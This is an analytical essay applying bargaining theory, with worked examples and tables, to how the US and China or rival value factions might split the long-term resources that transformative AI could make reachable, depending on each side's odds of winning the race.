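# How power at the AI transition could fix each party's share of the long-term future

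## The argument that the likely winner of the AI race can claim most of the future

The United States and China are competing for leadership in artificial intelligence, though in 2026 they agreed to open a new dialogue about it. The competition could lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A country that developed it well before its rival might be able to decide alone who controls everything the technology makes available. The two countries could instead agree beforehand how to divide it. In bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, how parties split the gains from an agreement depends heavily on what each would have without one. The theory therefore seems to imply that the likely winner of the AI race can hold out for most of the long-term future, and that everyone else gets roughly what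 their small chance of winning is worth.

The talks between the US and China so far have dealt with accidents and misuse of AI, and have not settled who would own what. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* described a further, unwritten understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If the two powers did try to settle who would own what,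 and never reached a deal, what would each of them hold?

### Bargaining problems

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates the theory with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have £20,000 to divide. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000.

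Now there is also a small chance each day that the housing market picks up and ends the talks. If it does, Aruna would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house worth £7,000 more to him than its price. Neither will settle for less than these fallback profits, which account for £10,000 of the £20,000 and leave £10,000 to bargain over. If they split that evenly, Aruna gains £8,000 and Mohan £12,000, at a price of £58,000. Mohan pays less than before only because his fallback is better than hers. If his fallback were £19,000 and she had none, only £1,000 would remain to split, and Aruna would get £500.

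Each fallback profit is a disagreement payoff, the amount one party receives if there is no agreement. The two payoffs together form the disagreement point, also called the threat point. The surplus, here £10,000, is what an agreement adds beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs.

The formal version goes back to the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) describes a bargaining problem as a pair (S, d). S is the set of feasible agreements, each written as a list of the parties' payoffs, and d is the disagreement point. At least one agreement in S must leave every party better off than d, since otherwise they would have no reason to negotiate. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about d by refusing. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating its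 entry into the European Union. If either side refuses, the country stays outside and keeps its present tariffs.

In this framework, two negotiations with the same S and the same d have the same solution, even if they differ in other ways. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this feature, and the objection matters in the AI case. A country's population, needs and moral claims do not affect its share unless they change what it can get by agreeing or by refusing. Esteban and Sákovics describe standard theory as a procedure that first reduces a real situation to a bargaining problem and then solves it. Most of what is disputable about AI is in the first step, especially the choice of d.

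### The argument, premise by premise

The AI version of the argument needs two more terms. Long-term resources are the matter and energy, on Earth and in space, that the transition to transformative AI would bring within reach. Forethought, a research organisation that studies this transition, discusses sunlight and other stars in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) and deals over whole galaxies in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. The paper presents it as a bad goal for a state to pursue, but adds that some key decision makers take it seriously.

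The argument then runs:

1. Without a deal, the race decides who controls the long-term resources.
2. The winner of the race takes nearly everything.
3. No party accepts an agreement worth less to it than its disagreement payoff.
4. Bargaining divides only the surplus.

Therefore each party's share follows its chance of winning.

Bargaining theory cannot establish that the race would decide the outcome if talks failed, because that is a claim about politics. One reason to believe it is that some actors would keep racing even if others stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that if only the cautious actors stop, others will carry on towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. But failed talks could also lead to war or to a halt on both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025)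 argues that a state which expected a rival's superintelligence to bring decisive military advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its existence, and so as grounds for espionage or military intervention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two superpowers and finds that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's own interest. If both governments separately came to that view, both might halt their programmes even without a deal, and neither would win. While both governments say openly that they are competing, it is natural to guess, though not certain, that the race would run to its end.

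The winner-takes-all premise depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's 2026 essay gives an illustrative example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, but after the race the winner would control 10,000 and the loser only 1. People who favour racing can hardly reject the premise because, as *The Manhattan Trap* observes, the case for a race already assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. Someone who doubts that assumption has less reason both to race and to concede the leader a large share.

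The premise that no party accepts less than its disagreement payoff, which theorists call individual rationality, seems almost trivial, since any party can refuse an agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that this premise can replace one of the assumptions Nash used to derive his solution, namely that the parties never settle on an agreement when another would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Individual rationality protects the trailing party (the one less likely to win) as well as the leader. A country with a one-in-ten chance of winning everything need not accept less than that chance is worth to it.

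The protection, however, assumes that a refusal leaves the trailing party's one chance in ten intact. Nash's 1950 paper covers only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which excludes two powers racing for military dominance.

The last premise is that each side first secures its fallback and the two then bargain over the rest, as in the house example. Suppose that the long-term resources are worth 100, that the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and that both parties value resources in strict proportion to the amount. The disagreement payoffs are then 90 for the leader and 10 for the other party. These add up to 100, so there is no surplus to bargain over, and the only division both sides will accept is 90 to 10.

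If the race itself would destroy part of the prize, an agreement to avoid it creates a surplus to divide. If racing used up a tenth of the prize, the disagreement payoffs would fall to 81 and 9, and an even split of the 10 saved would give the leader 86 and the trailing party 14. If racing used up half, the same calculation gives 70 and 30. The more an agreement saves, the closer an even split of the savings brings the shares to equality. The conclusion therefore needs a condition that the four premises do not contain, which is that the surplus is small compared with the prize or that the parties divide it in proportion to their odds. Otherwise, shares follow the chance of winning only roughly.

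### Tomasik's early version

Brian Tomasik made the argument before the current rivalry, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013, last updated 2018), and applied it to rival value systems. Writing from the standpoint of people who want to reduce suffering, he imagines one movement that wants to preserve wild nature as it is and another that wants to spare wild animals pain. They race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can enforce its values on everything that civilisation might ever reach. If they compromise instead, each side's probability of winning an all-or-nothing fight seems to him to be what matters, because no faction would accept a compromise worth less to it than that probability multiplied by the value of total victory.

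Tomasik says the essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. He also points to the political scientist James Fearon, who had likewise observed that two well-informed states should always prefer a settlement to war, and that the settlement should roughly match each side's odds of victory.

Tomasik does not present any of this as just, and nothing in the four premises suggests that the leader deserves its share. He writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", whether people like it or not, although common intuitions about fairness and democracy favor giving everyone an equal say. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read either as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on or as advice to an arbitrator, and Tomasik is making a prediction.

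Tomasik thinks a party's odds of winning depend roughly on its money, political and cultural influence, technology, and potential for growth. In his view, a small movement that expects to grow should therefore not settle early for too small a share. He compares such a movement to a startup whose founders must decide whether to take an early offer.

His essay also describes a case where the split differs from the odds of winning. A faction that wants only paperclips has twice the power of one that wants only staples. A split based on power alone would give the staple faction a third of all resources. If both factions value resources in proportion to their amount, neither gains from this deal, because a guaranteed third is worth as much as a one-in-three chance of the whole. Now suppose someone finds a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple faction can offer to put paperclips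 there in return for more than a third of the resources, and both factions gain. This is in tension with the word "necessarily", because the split also depends on what each party can add to an agreement, and a weak party may have a lot to add.

### Why the date of the bargain matters

Roth calls the disagreement point the "status quo" and defines it as what the players get if they reach no agreement. A country that fails to join the European Union keeps much the same position as before, but two powers on the way to transformative AI would end up far from their current positions without an agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which is about bargaining between people and AI systems, notes that bargaining theory does not require the disagreement point to be what a party had before the parties met.

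In Forethought's illustrative numbers, there are 10,000 units to divide and the leader has a 90% chance of winning. The example here also assumes that each party's payoff equals the number of units it receives and that the parties split any surplus evenly.

| What a refusal leaves each party with | Leader's disagreement payoff | Trailing party's disagreement payoff | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|
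| Before the transition: today's holdings | 10 | 10 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| At the transition: a chance of winning | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | about 9,000 and 1,000 |
| After the transition: the result of the race | 10,000 | 1 | nearly everything and 1 |

The trailing party's share drops from a half to a tenth and then to a ten-thousandth, even though the parties and the resources stay the same. Signing early is not enough to secure an equal split. If both sides believe that failed talks mean a race to the finish, their odds of winning that race are already their disagreement point, no matter how early they negotiate. Today's holdings set the terms only if refusing a deal would leave things as they are.

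After the race, the loser no longer has even a chance of winning to bargain with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could in principle bind themselves in advance to share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to each than a 20% chance of all of it. Once superintelligence exists, the winner has no such reason to share. Tomasik likewise thinks the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes to settle it. He adds that such trades depend on robust ways to maintain a compromise, which are much harder to secure if one faction already controls everything and has no opposition.

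The sections on bargaining solutions, stalling and threats cover whether the premises about refusal and the surplus hold. Those on the costs of racing, decisive advantage, blocking power and shared catastrophe cover whether the race would be decisive and whether its winner would take nearly everything. Two more sections cover what an early deal gains and whether the winner would keep it, both of which the four premises take for granted. The history of newly reachable territory, from the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494 to the treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and outer space, then provides a check on the conclusion that shares follow power.

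## How bargaining solutions turn a chance of winning into a share

The 86–14 and 70–30 splits worked out earlier assume, for simplicity, that a 90% chance of winning 100 is worth exactly 90 and that the parties divide the surplus evenly. Replacing these assumptions requires a way to value the gamble of racing, as well as a bargaining solution, which is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem. Theorists have proposed several solutions, which can differ a good deal on what a trailing party gets, but much less once its rival is almost certain to win.

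### Putting a value on the race

Nash's 1950 paper starts with a man who will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac, depending on a coin toss. Nash notes that if the man's preferences over such gambles are consistent, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A race to transformative AI is the same kind of gamble. For a party with a chance p of winning, the disagreement payoff is p times the utility of winning plus (1 − p) times the utility of losing. A later section covers where p comes from.

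Utility may not be proportional to resources. Many people would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount a party values as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral party it equals the average outcome, here $50, and for a risk-averse party it is lower. In the AI case, a party's certainty equivalent is the smallest share of the long-term resources it would accept instead of racing.

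Using an average as the disagreement payoff makes sense only if the parties settle before they know who wins. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition from earlier work under which no party would rather wait for the uncertainty to resolve than settle at once using expected payoffs. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) studies a family of solutions for such situations that includes two of the three below, Nash's and equal gains.

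### Nash's solution

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all. Kıbrıs states them as four axioms:

1. No other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off (Pareto optimality).
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff (symmetry).
3. Changing the units in which one party's utility is measured does not change the actual agreement (scale invariance).
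4. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it (contraction independence).

The only solution that satisfies all four is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs.

The proof begins by choosing units of utility, as scale invariance permits, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). Every feasible agreement then lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. If one lay above it, the parties could agree on a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest, and the product for that lottery would exceed 1. The feasible agreements therefore fit inside a larger region that is symmetric between the parties and has this line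 as its upper edge. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality together require the solution to be (1, 1). Contraction independence then requires the same solution in the original problem.

None of the axioms mentions power. Under this solution, a leader does better than its rival only because of its disagreement payoff or the set of feasible agreements. Kıbrıs also describes a version that drops symmetry and weights each party's gain by its bargaining power. Using that version for the AI race risks counting the leader's advantage twice, since its chance of winning is already included in the disagreement point.

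### The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a different condition and showed that the new set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. Under their condition, a party should not end up worse off when the set of possible agreements grows without raising the other party's best possible payoff. Nash's solution sometimes violates this condition.

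The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the distance from its disagreement payoff to its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while the other still received its disagreement payoff. Each party's disagreement payoff is the baseline for measuring its own gains and also limits the other's ideal payoff, so the stronger a leader's fallback, the lower its rival's ideal payoff.

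Under the equal-gains solution, which Kıbrıs calls the egalitarian rule, both parties gain the same number of units of utility over their disagreement payoffs. This makes sense only if the two parties' units are comparable. Kalai (1977) proved in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* that under plausible axioms the bargainers must be making such comparisons. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains with it over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. With simple payoffs, all three solutions give a tariff of ½. Doubling every number in the Union's utility scale doesn't change its preferences or the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs, but it raises the equal-gains tariff to ⅔.

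Under all three solutions, a party nevertheless gets more from the agreement when its fallback, or disagreement payoff, improves. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found this for the best-known solutions, which Bossert, in separate work on the same property, identifies as the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions. With three or more parties, some whose fallbacks have not changed may also gain.

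### When both parties value resources in proportion to the amount

Suppose that the prize is worth 1, both parties are risk-neutral, and the leader wins with probability p. Racing costs the leader c₁ and the trailing party c₂. The disagreement payoffs are then:

d₁ = p − c₁ and d₂ = 1 − p − c₂

These add up to 1 − c₁ − c₂, so an agreement saves c₁ + c₂. Nash showed that when the parties can transfer utility like money, his solution gives them equal profits, which here means half the saving each. The leader's share is:

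p − c₁ + (c₁ + c₂)/2 = p + (c₂ − c₁)/2

The other two solutions give the same answer if neither disagreement payoff is negative. Each party's largest possible gain is then the whole saving, so if both get the same fraction of their largest gain, they also gain the same amount.

The formula includes the two sides' losses from racing only as a difference, so if both would lose the same amount, the leader gets exactly p, however large that amount is. With p at 0.9, losses of 0.01 for the leader and 0.09 for its rival raise the leader's share to 94%. If the losses are swapped, the leader gets 86%, as in the earlier example, where racing used up a tenth of the prize. The trailing party did better than its odds in that example because destroying part of the prize mostly hurts the party that expects to win it.

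A leader might reply that it should also get nine-tenths of the saving. The weighted version of Nash's solution gives it that much if its gain has a weight of 0.9, which brings its overall share back to 90%. But to justify that weight, the leader would need some source of bargaining power other than its chance of winning, such as greater patience in the talks.

### When the parties' values are not directly opposed

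In the linear case, whatever one party gains the other loses, apart from the costs of racing. The contest over wild nature that Tomasik imagines, between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, is different. Each side rates outcomes from 0 (total defeat) to 100 (total victory). Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so the disagreement payoffs are 80 and 20. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get x, the most the ecologists can get is:

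y = 100 − x²/100

Under the Nash solution, the parties maximise (x − 20)(y − 80), which equals (x − 20)(20 − x²/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x² − 40x − 2,000 = 0, so x is 33.3 and y is 88.9. Tomasik, who worked from a table of even-numbered values, got about (34, 88).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The welfarists could get at most 44.7 if the ecologists kept 80, a gain of 24.7, and the ecologists could get at most 96 if the welfarists kept 20, a gain of 16. The curve allows each side about 55% of its largest gain. The equal-gains solution requires x − 20 = y − 80, which, combined with the curve, gives x² + 100x − 4,000 = 0.

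| | Animal welfarists | Deep ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 80 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 |

Under every solution, both sides get more than their odds of winning would give them, even though racing causes no losses in this example. This is possible because the concessions that matter most to one side take little from the other. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists' score by only 4 points. In Tomasik's story, the ecologists care most about species diversity and large, majestic animals. The welfarists could remove the insects that the large animals do not depend on, keep some of everything to preserve diversity, and replace some animals with robots that do not suffer. If the two sides' values were directly opposed, the curve would be the straight line x + y = 100, and there would be no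 surplus.

The choice of solution changes the welfarists' payoff by about 3 points, but their odds of winning matter far more. With an even chance, they would get 60.8 under the Nash solution instead of 33.3. These payoffs measure how satisfied a faction is with the outcome. A faction at 33.3 values its deal as much as a one-in-three chance of total victory, but it might control much more or much less than a third of the resources.

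### When each tenfold increase is worth the same

States, unlike Tomasik's factions, might want much the same resources for much the same purposes. A deal could still benefit both if they are risk-averse. In Forethought's two-power model, where the winner again gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, a party with r units has a utility of log₁₀(r). Going from 1 unit to 10 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so the disagreement payoffs are 4p for the leader and 4(1 − p) for the trailing party. To turn these back into resources, one finds the amounts whose logarithms they are. The certainty equivalents are:

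10^(4p) for the leader and 10^(4(1 − p)) for the trailing party

At even odds, each side would accept 100 units, or 1% of the total, rather than race. At p = 0.9 the leader needs 3,981 units and the trailing party only 2.5. Many divisions would therefore satisfy both, and Forethought works out that range without choosing a point in it. Nash's solution does choose one. It maximises:

(log₁₀(x) − 4p)(log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p))

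where x is the leader's amount. At the maximum, each party's resources multiplied by its gain in utility come to the same number. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer or some patient trial and error gives these figures:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts (units) | Least the trailing party accepts (units) | Leader's Nash share | Trailing party's Nash share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
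| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The shares stay close to the odds. At p = 0.9 the leader gets 88.5%, although it would accept less than 40% rather than race, because the trailing party gains even more from a deal. The agreement raises the trailing party's utility from 0.4 to about 3.06, and the leader's only from 3.6 to about 3.95. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, so it depends on the percentage change in each gain. The trailing party's gain is already so large that a few more units hardly change it in percentage terms. A bigger prize slightly reduces the trailing party's share. If the winner got ten billion units instead of ten thousand, the leader's Nash share at p = 0.9 would be 89.4%, and it approaches 90% as the prize grows further.

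The other solutions disagree more here than they did in Tomasik's example. At p = 0.9, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the leader 84.9%. If both parties gain equally in logarithmic utility, each multiplies its certainty equivalent by about 2.5, which leaves the leader with 99.94% of the resources and the trailing party with about 6 units. Splitting the gains evenly in units of resources above each certainty equivalent instead gives the trailing party 30.1%. These last two calculations involve the same two countries and differ only in how they measure gains, so the claim that a deal "splits the gains equally" has little meaning without specifying what is being counted.

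The assumption that both sides are equally risk-averse matters just as much. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. In the accession example, making the candidate country risk-averse lowers the Nash tariff from ½ to ⅓. The effect is larger in the two-power model. The next table shows the trailing party's Nash share at p = 0.9, where "logarithmic" means risk-averse in the way Forethought assumes.

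| | Trailing party risk-neutral | Trailing party logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Leader risk-neutral | about 10% | 1.9% |
| Leader logarithmic | 37.8% | 11.5% |

With the same odds and the same bargaining solution, the trailing party's share ranges from under 2% to nearly 38%. A government that wants a secure portion of the future bargains from a weak position against a rival willing to gamble for all of it.

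Nash assumed that bargainers fully know each other's preferences. If they don't, each has a reason to seem less worried about losing than it is. Kıbrıs describes a version of the tariff negotiation in which each side does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims. The same is true of the four cases in the table. If both powers claimed to be risk-neutral and were believed, they would end up with a split of about 90–10, slightly worse for the trailing party than if both had been honest.

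### The most that a deal can leave the trailing party

When both sides are equally risk-averse, the solutions above give the trailing party a share of anywhere from 0.06% to 30.1% at the same odds. Its share has an upper limit that does not depend on which solution the parties use.

Suppose there are R units to divide, and each party cares only about its own amount and always wants more. Let C be the leader's certainty equivalent for the race. If the solution respects individual rationality, the leader's amount must be worth at least as much to it as the race is. By definition, the race is worth exactly as much to it as C guaranteed units. Since the leader prefers more to less, it must get at least C. The two amounts cannot add up to more than R, so the trailing party gets at most:

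R − C

The proof does not rely on symmetry, scale invariance, or any assumption about bargaining skill or the trailing party's preferences. If there are several trailing parties, the limit applies to their combined share. In Forethought's model, this limit is 60.2% of the resources at p = 0.9, 36.9% at 0.95 and 8.8% at 0.99.

A rule can exceed the limit only if it doesn't depend on what the leader could get by refusing. Kıbrıs gives the example of the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the parties' utilities and takes no account of the disagreement point. With logarithmic utilities, it always divides the resources equally. An arbitrator might find that attractive, but a leader with a 99% chance of winning would get 5,000 units when it needs 9,120 to accept. Forethought calculates that a leader with these preferences would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning was below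 about 92%.

As p approaches 1, the leader's certainty equivalent approaches the winner's whole prize, so if that prize is everything, R − C approaches zero. For a risk-neutral leader with a 99% chance of winning, R − C is about 1% of the resources. With logarithmic utility, the share is roughly 9.2 times the chance of an upset when that chance is small (9.2 is 4 times the natural logarithm of 10). This risk-averse leader would give up much more than fair odds justify to insure against losing, but the amount still falls to zero as the risk does.

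The assumptions behind this limit can fail. Tomasik mentions egoists who might want only one immortal copy of themselves, perhaps with a few backups. If a leader had no use for more than a tenth of the resources, its certainty equivalent could never exceed a tenth, and nine-tenths would be available to others even if its victory were certain. A leader might also care how the trailing party uses its share, as the deep ecologists do, and accept fewer resources in return for a use it likes.

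Some preferences make a division harder. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent would rather have an even chance of all the matter than half of it for certain, and would need about 71% to give up the gamble. Two such agents with even odds would together need about 141%, so no fixed division could satisfy both. They could still agree to draw lots for everything, which Nash's framework allows, and avoid the waste of a race.

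In the linear case, the leader's certainty equivalent is p − c₁, where c₁ is its loss from the race itself, so the trailing party can get at most 1 − p + c₁. Even when the leader is certain to win (p = 1), this limit is c₁ rather than zero, because the leader would give up as much as c₁ if a deal were the only way to avoid racing.

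## Leaving the talks and stalling them are different threats

Talks may not produce an agreement because one side walks out, both sides stall for years, or an outside event cuts the talks short. The splits worked out so far used the value of the race as the disagreement point whichever of these happens. But a leader with a 90% chance of winning the race gets a different share in each case, and under some conditions gets no more than an even split. Nash's 1950 framework cannot distinguish the cases because it does not model the talks. Later theorists modelled the offers and refusals one by one.

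### The alternating-offers game

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counterproposal one round later. There is no last round. A share received one round from now is worth only δ times the same share today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, each round of delay reduces the value of a player's eventual share by a tenth.

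Osborne's (2018) lecture slides, *ECO2030*, start with shorter versions of the game, which make the solution easier to follow. If there is only one proposal and a refusal leaves both players with nothing, the proposer can keep the whole pie. If the other player may make one final counterproposal, that player would take the whole pie in the second round. The whole pie next round is worth δ today, so the first player has to offer δ and keeps 1 − δ.

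In Rubinstein's game nobody has the last word. Suppose that whoever is proposing always ends up with M. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets M then, which is worth δM now. The current proposer therefore offers δM and keeps the rest:

M = 1 − δM, so M = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ at 0.9, the first mover gets 52.6% of the pie. With δ at 0.99, which could describe the same players exchanging offers more quickly, it gets 50.3%. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches 50–50.

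That calculation assumed that every proposer gets the same amount. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that this must be true, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reproduces. The proof considers only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which neither player relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out. Let M be the most a proposer can get in any such equilibrium, and m the least. The other player can secure at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. The other player can get at most δM by refusing, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

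If the players differ in patience, the first mover gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ its opponent's. When offers come in quick succession, a party that discounts the future at 2% a year gets two-thirds of the pie against one that discounts at 4%. A leader could cite this result to argue that its patience earns it extra weight in Nash's solution. The result depends heavily on how delay hurts the players, though. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount per round. The one who loses less per round then gets the whole pie if it moves first, however small the difference.

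The result also depends on having only two players. In an example of Shaked's, three players take turns proposing, and all must consent. If δ is at least ½, any division can be an equilibrium. When a proposer asks for more than expected, the players come to expect that the whole pie will go to someone it has offered less than half. That player refuses the offer, because the whole pie next round is worth at least half a pie today. A negotiation among several laboratories or states may therefore have no single predicted outcome, even if everyone knows everyone's odds.

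### Which payoffs belong in the disagreement point

Parties may settle because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will break down before anyone agrees. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents an alternating-offers model for each motive. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very slight, but the disagreement point used in that solution has to match the motive.

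According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement point depends on what drives the parties to agree. If it is delay, the disagreement point is what they receive while the talks drag on, such as what a firm and its workers live on during a strike. If it is the risk of breakdown, the disagreement point is what each party would have after a breakdown. The value of walking out is not part of the disagreement point in either case, although economists who model wage talks commonly include it.

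When both motives are present, the survey combines them. Let λ be the yearly rate at which outside events end the talks, ρ a party's yearly discount rate, and b its payoff after a breakdown. If the party receives nothing while the talks last, its disagreement payoff is:

λb/(λ + ρ)

A breakdown that is likely to come soon counts almost in full, and one that is probably decades away hardly counts.

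### The outside option principle

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good. Under the outside option principle, it affects the agreement only if it beats what the party would get by staying. If two equally patient parties are dividing a pie of 100 and exchange offers quickly, each expects 50. A party that could leave and collect 30 cannot credibly threaten to do so, since it would get 20 less than by staying. If it could collect 70, its rival must offer 70, but no more, to keep it in the talks.

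A party receives a disagreement payoff of 30 while it holds out, without having to leave the talks, so delay hurts it less than it hurts its rival. It gets the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 in total. The table compares the two cases when the rival has no fallback.

| Value of the party's fallback | Split if it is an outside option | Split if it is a disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50–50 | 65–35 |
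| 50 | 50–50 | 75–25 |
| 70 | 70–30 | 85–15 |
| 90 | 90–10 | 95–5 |
| 99 | 99–1 | 99.5–0.5 |

The distinction would also have changed the price in the house sale described earlier. A chance upturn in the market would have ended those talks, so the fallback profits of £3,000 and £7,000 belonged in the disagreement point. If Aruna and Mohan could have taken these alternatives whenever they liked, the profits would have been outside options. Each expects £10,000 from an even split, more than either could get by leaving, so neither could credibly have threatened to leave. The price would have stayed at £60,000 instead of falling to £58,000.

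The principle depends on the rules about leaving. In the standard model, a party can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so its opponent has a last chance to keep it in the talks. Shaked examined the case where a party can leave as soon as its own offer is refused. It can then present the offer as final, and there are several equilibria, in only some of which the opponent believes the threat. A leader able to start an all-out sprint the moment its terms were rejected might be in that position. Binmore and colleagues also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though from a model that is not strictly comparable.

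### Which kind of threat the AI race is

In the earlier example, the leader had a 90% chance of winning and the race used up a tenth of the prize. The 86–14 split came from treating the parties' expected payoffs from racing, 81 and 9, as their disagreement payoffs. Whether that is right depends on what happens to the race while the parties talk.

Suppose both sides pause their programmes during the talks, and either can leave and restart the race. Stalling brings neither side closer to winning, so the race is an outside option. Racing is worth 81 to the leader, which is more than an even split would give it, so the trailing party must concede 81 but no more, and the split is 81–19. If racing would use up half the prize, it is worth only 45 to the leader. The leader would then do better to accept 50 than to leave, so the split is 50–50, compared with 70–30 in the disagreement-point calculation.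 A pause during the talks could therefore be worth a great deal to the trailing party, even if it did not change the odds of winning the race. For the same reason, the leader might refuse to pause until the two sides had settled the shares.

Without a pause, a party may gain by stalling. If the transition were gradual, the leader might take control of the resources piece by piece while its diplomats kept talking. If a permanent stalemate is worth 81 to the leader and 9 to the trailing party, these are disagreement payoffs in the strict sense, and the 86–14 split is correct. If stalling brings only the ordinary income from today's AI, the split is instead close to even, as it was when today's holdings set the terms, and it would stay so even if the leader's holdings doubled during the stalemate. But this near-even split requires a stalemate in which nobody ever wins, which is hard to reconcile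 with two governments still racing.

It seems more realistic that the race continues during the talks and that, at some unpredictable time, one side wins and has no further need to negotiate. Winning is then a risk that ends the talks. The values of 81 and 9 become breakdown payoffs, and how much they count depends on how soon the race is likely to end. If both parties discount the future at 3% a year and receive nothing in the meantime, the formula above gives these splits:

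| Yearly rate at which the race is decided | Leader's disagreement payoff | Trailing party's disagreement payoff | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7.4 | 0.8 | 53–47 |
| 3% | 40.5 | 4.5 | 68–32 |
| 30% | 73.6 | 8.2 | 83–17 |

So a leader with the same odds of winning can claim much more when the race is close to ending. Patience also raises the leader's share. Parties that care about resources lasting billions of years might hardly mind a few decades' delay, and if ρ is close to zero, the leader's share is close to 86 even in a slow race. The low figures in the table also depend on the leader being unable to speed up the race. If it could leave the talks and finish the race quickly on the same terms, it would have an outside option worth 81 and would accept no less.

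Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, explains intuitively why a risk of breakdown can lead to an even split. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less incentive to be tough. This reasoning works when a breakdown ruins both sides. But in the AI example, a leader offered an even split would gain 31 from an immediate breakdown, so it has an incentive to be tough. Esteban and Sákovics's approach suits this case better because it derives the agreement from how the direct conflict after failed talks would end.

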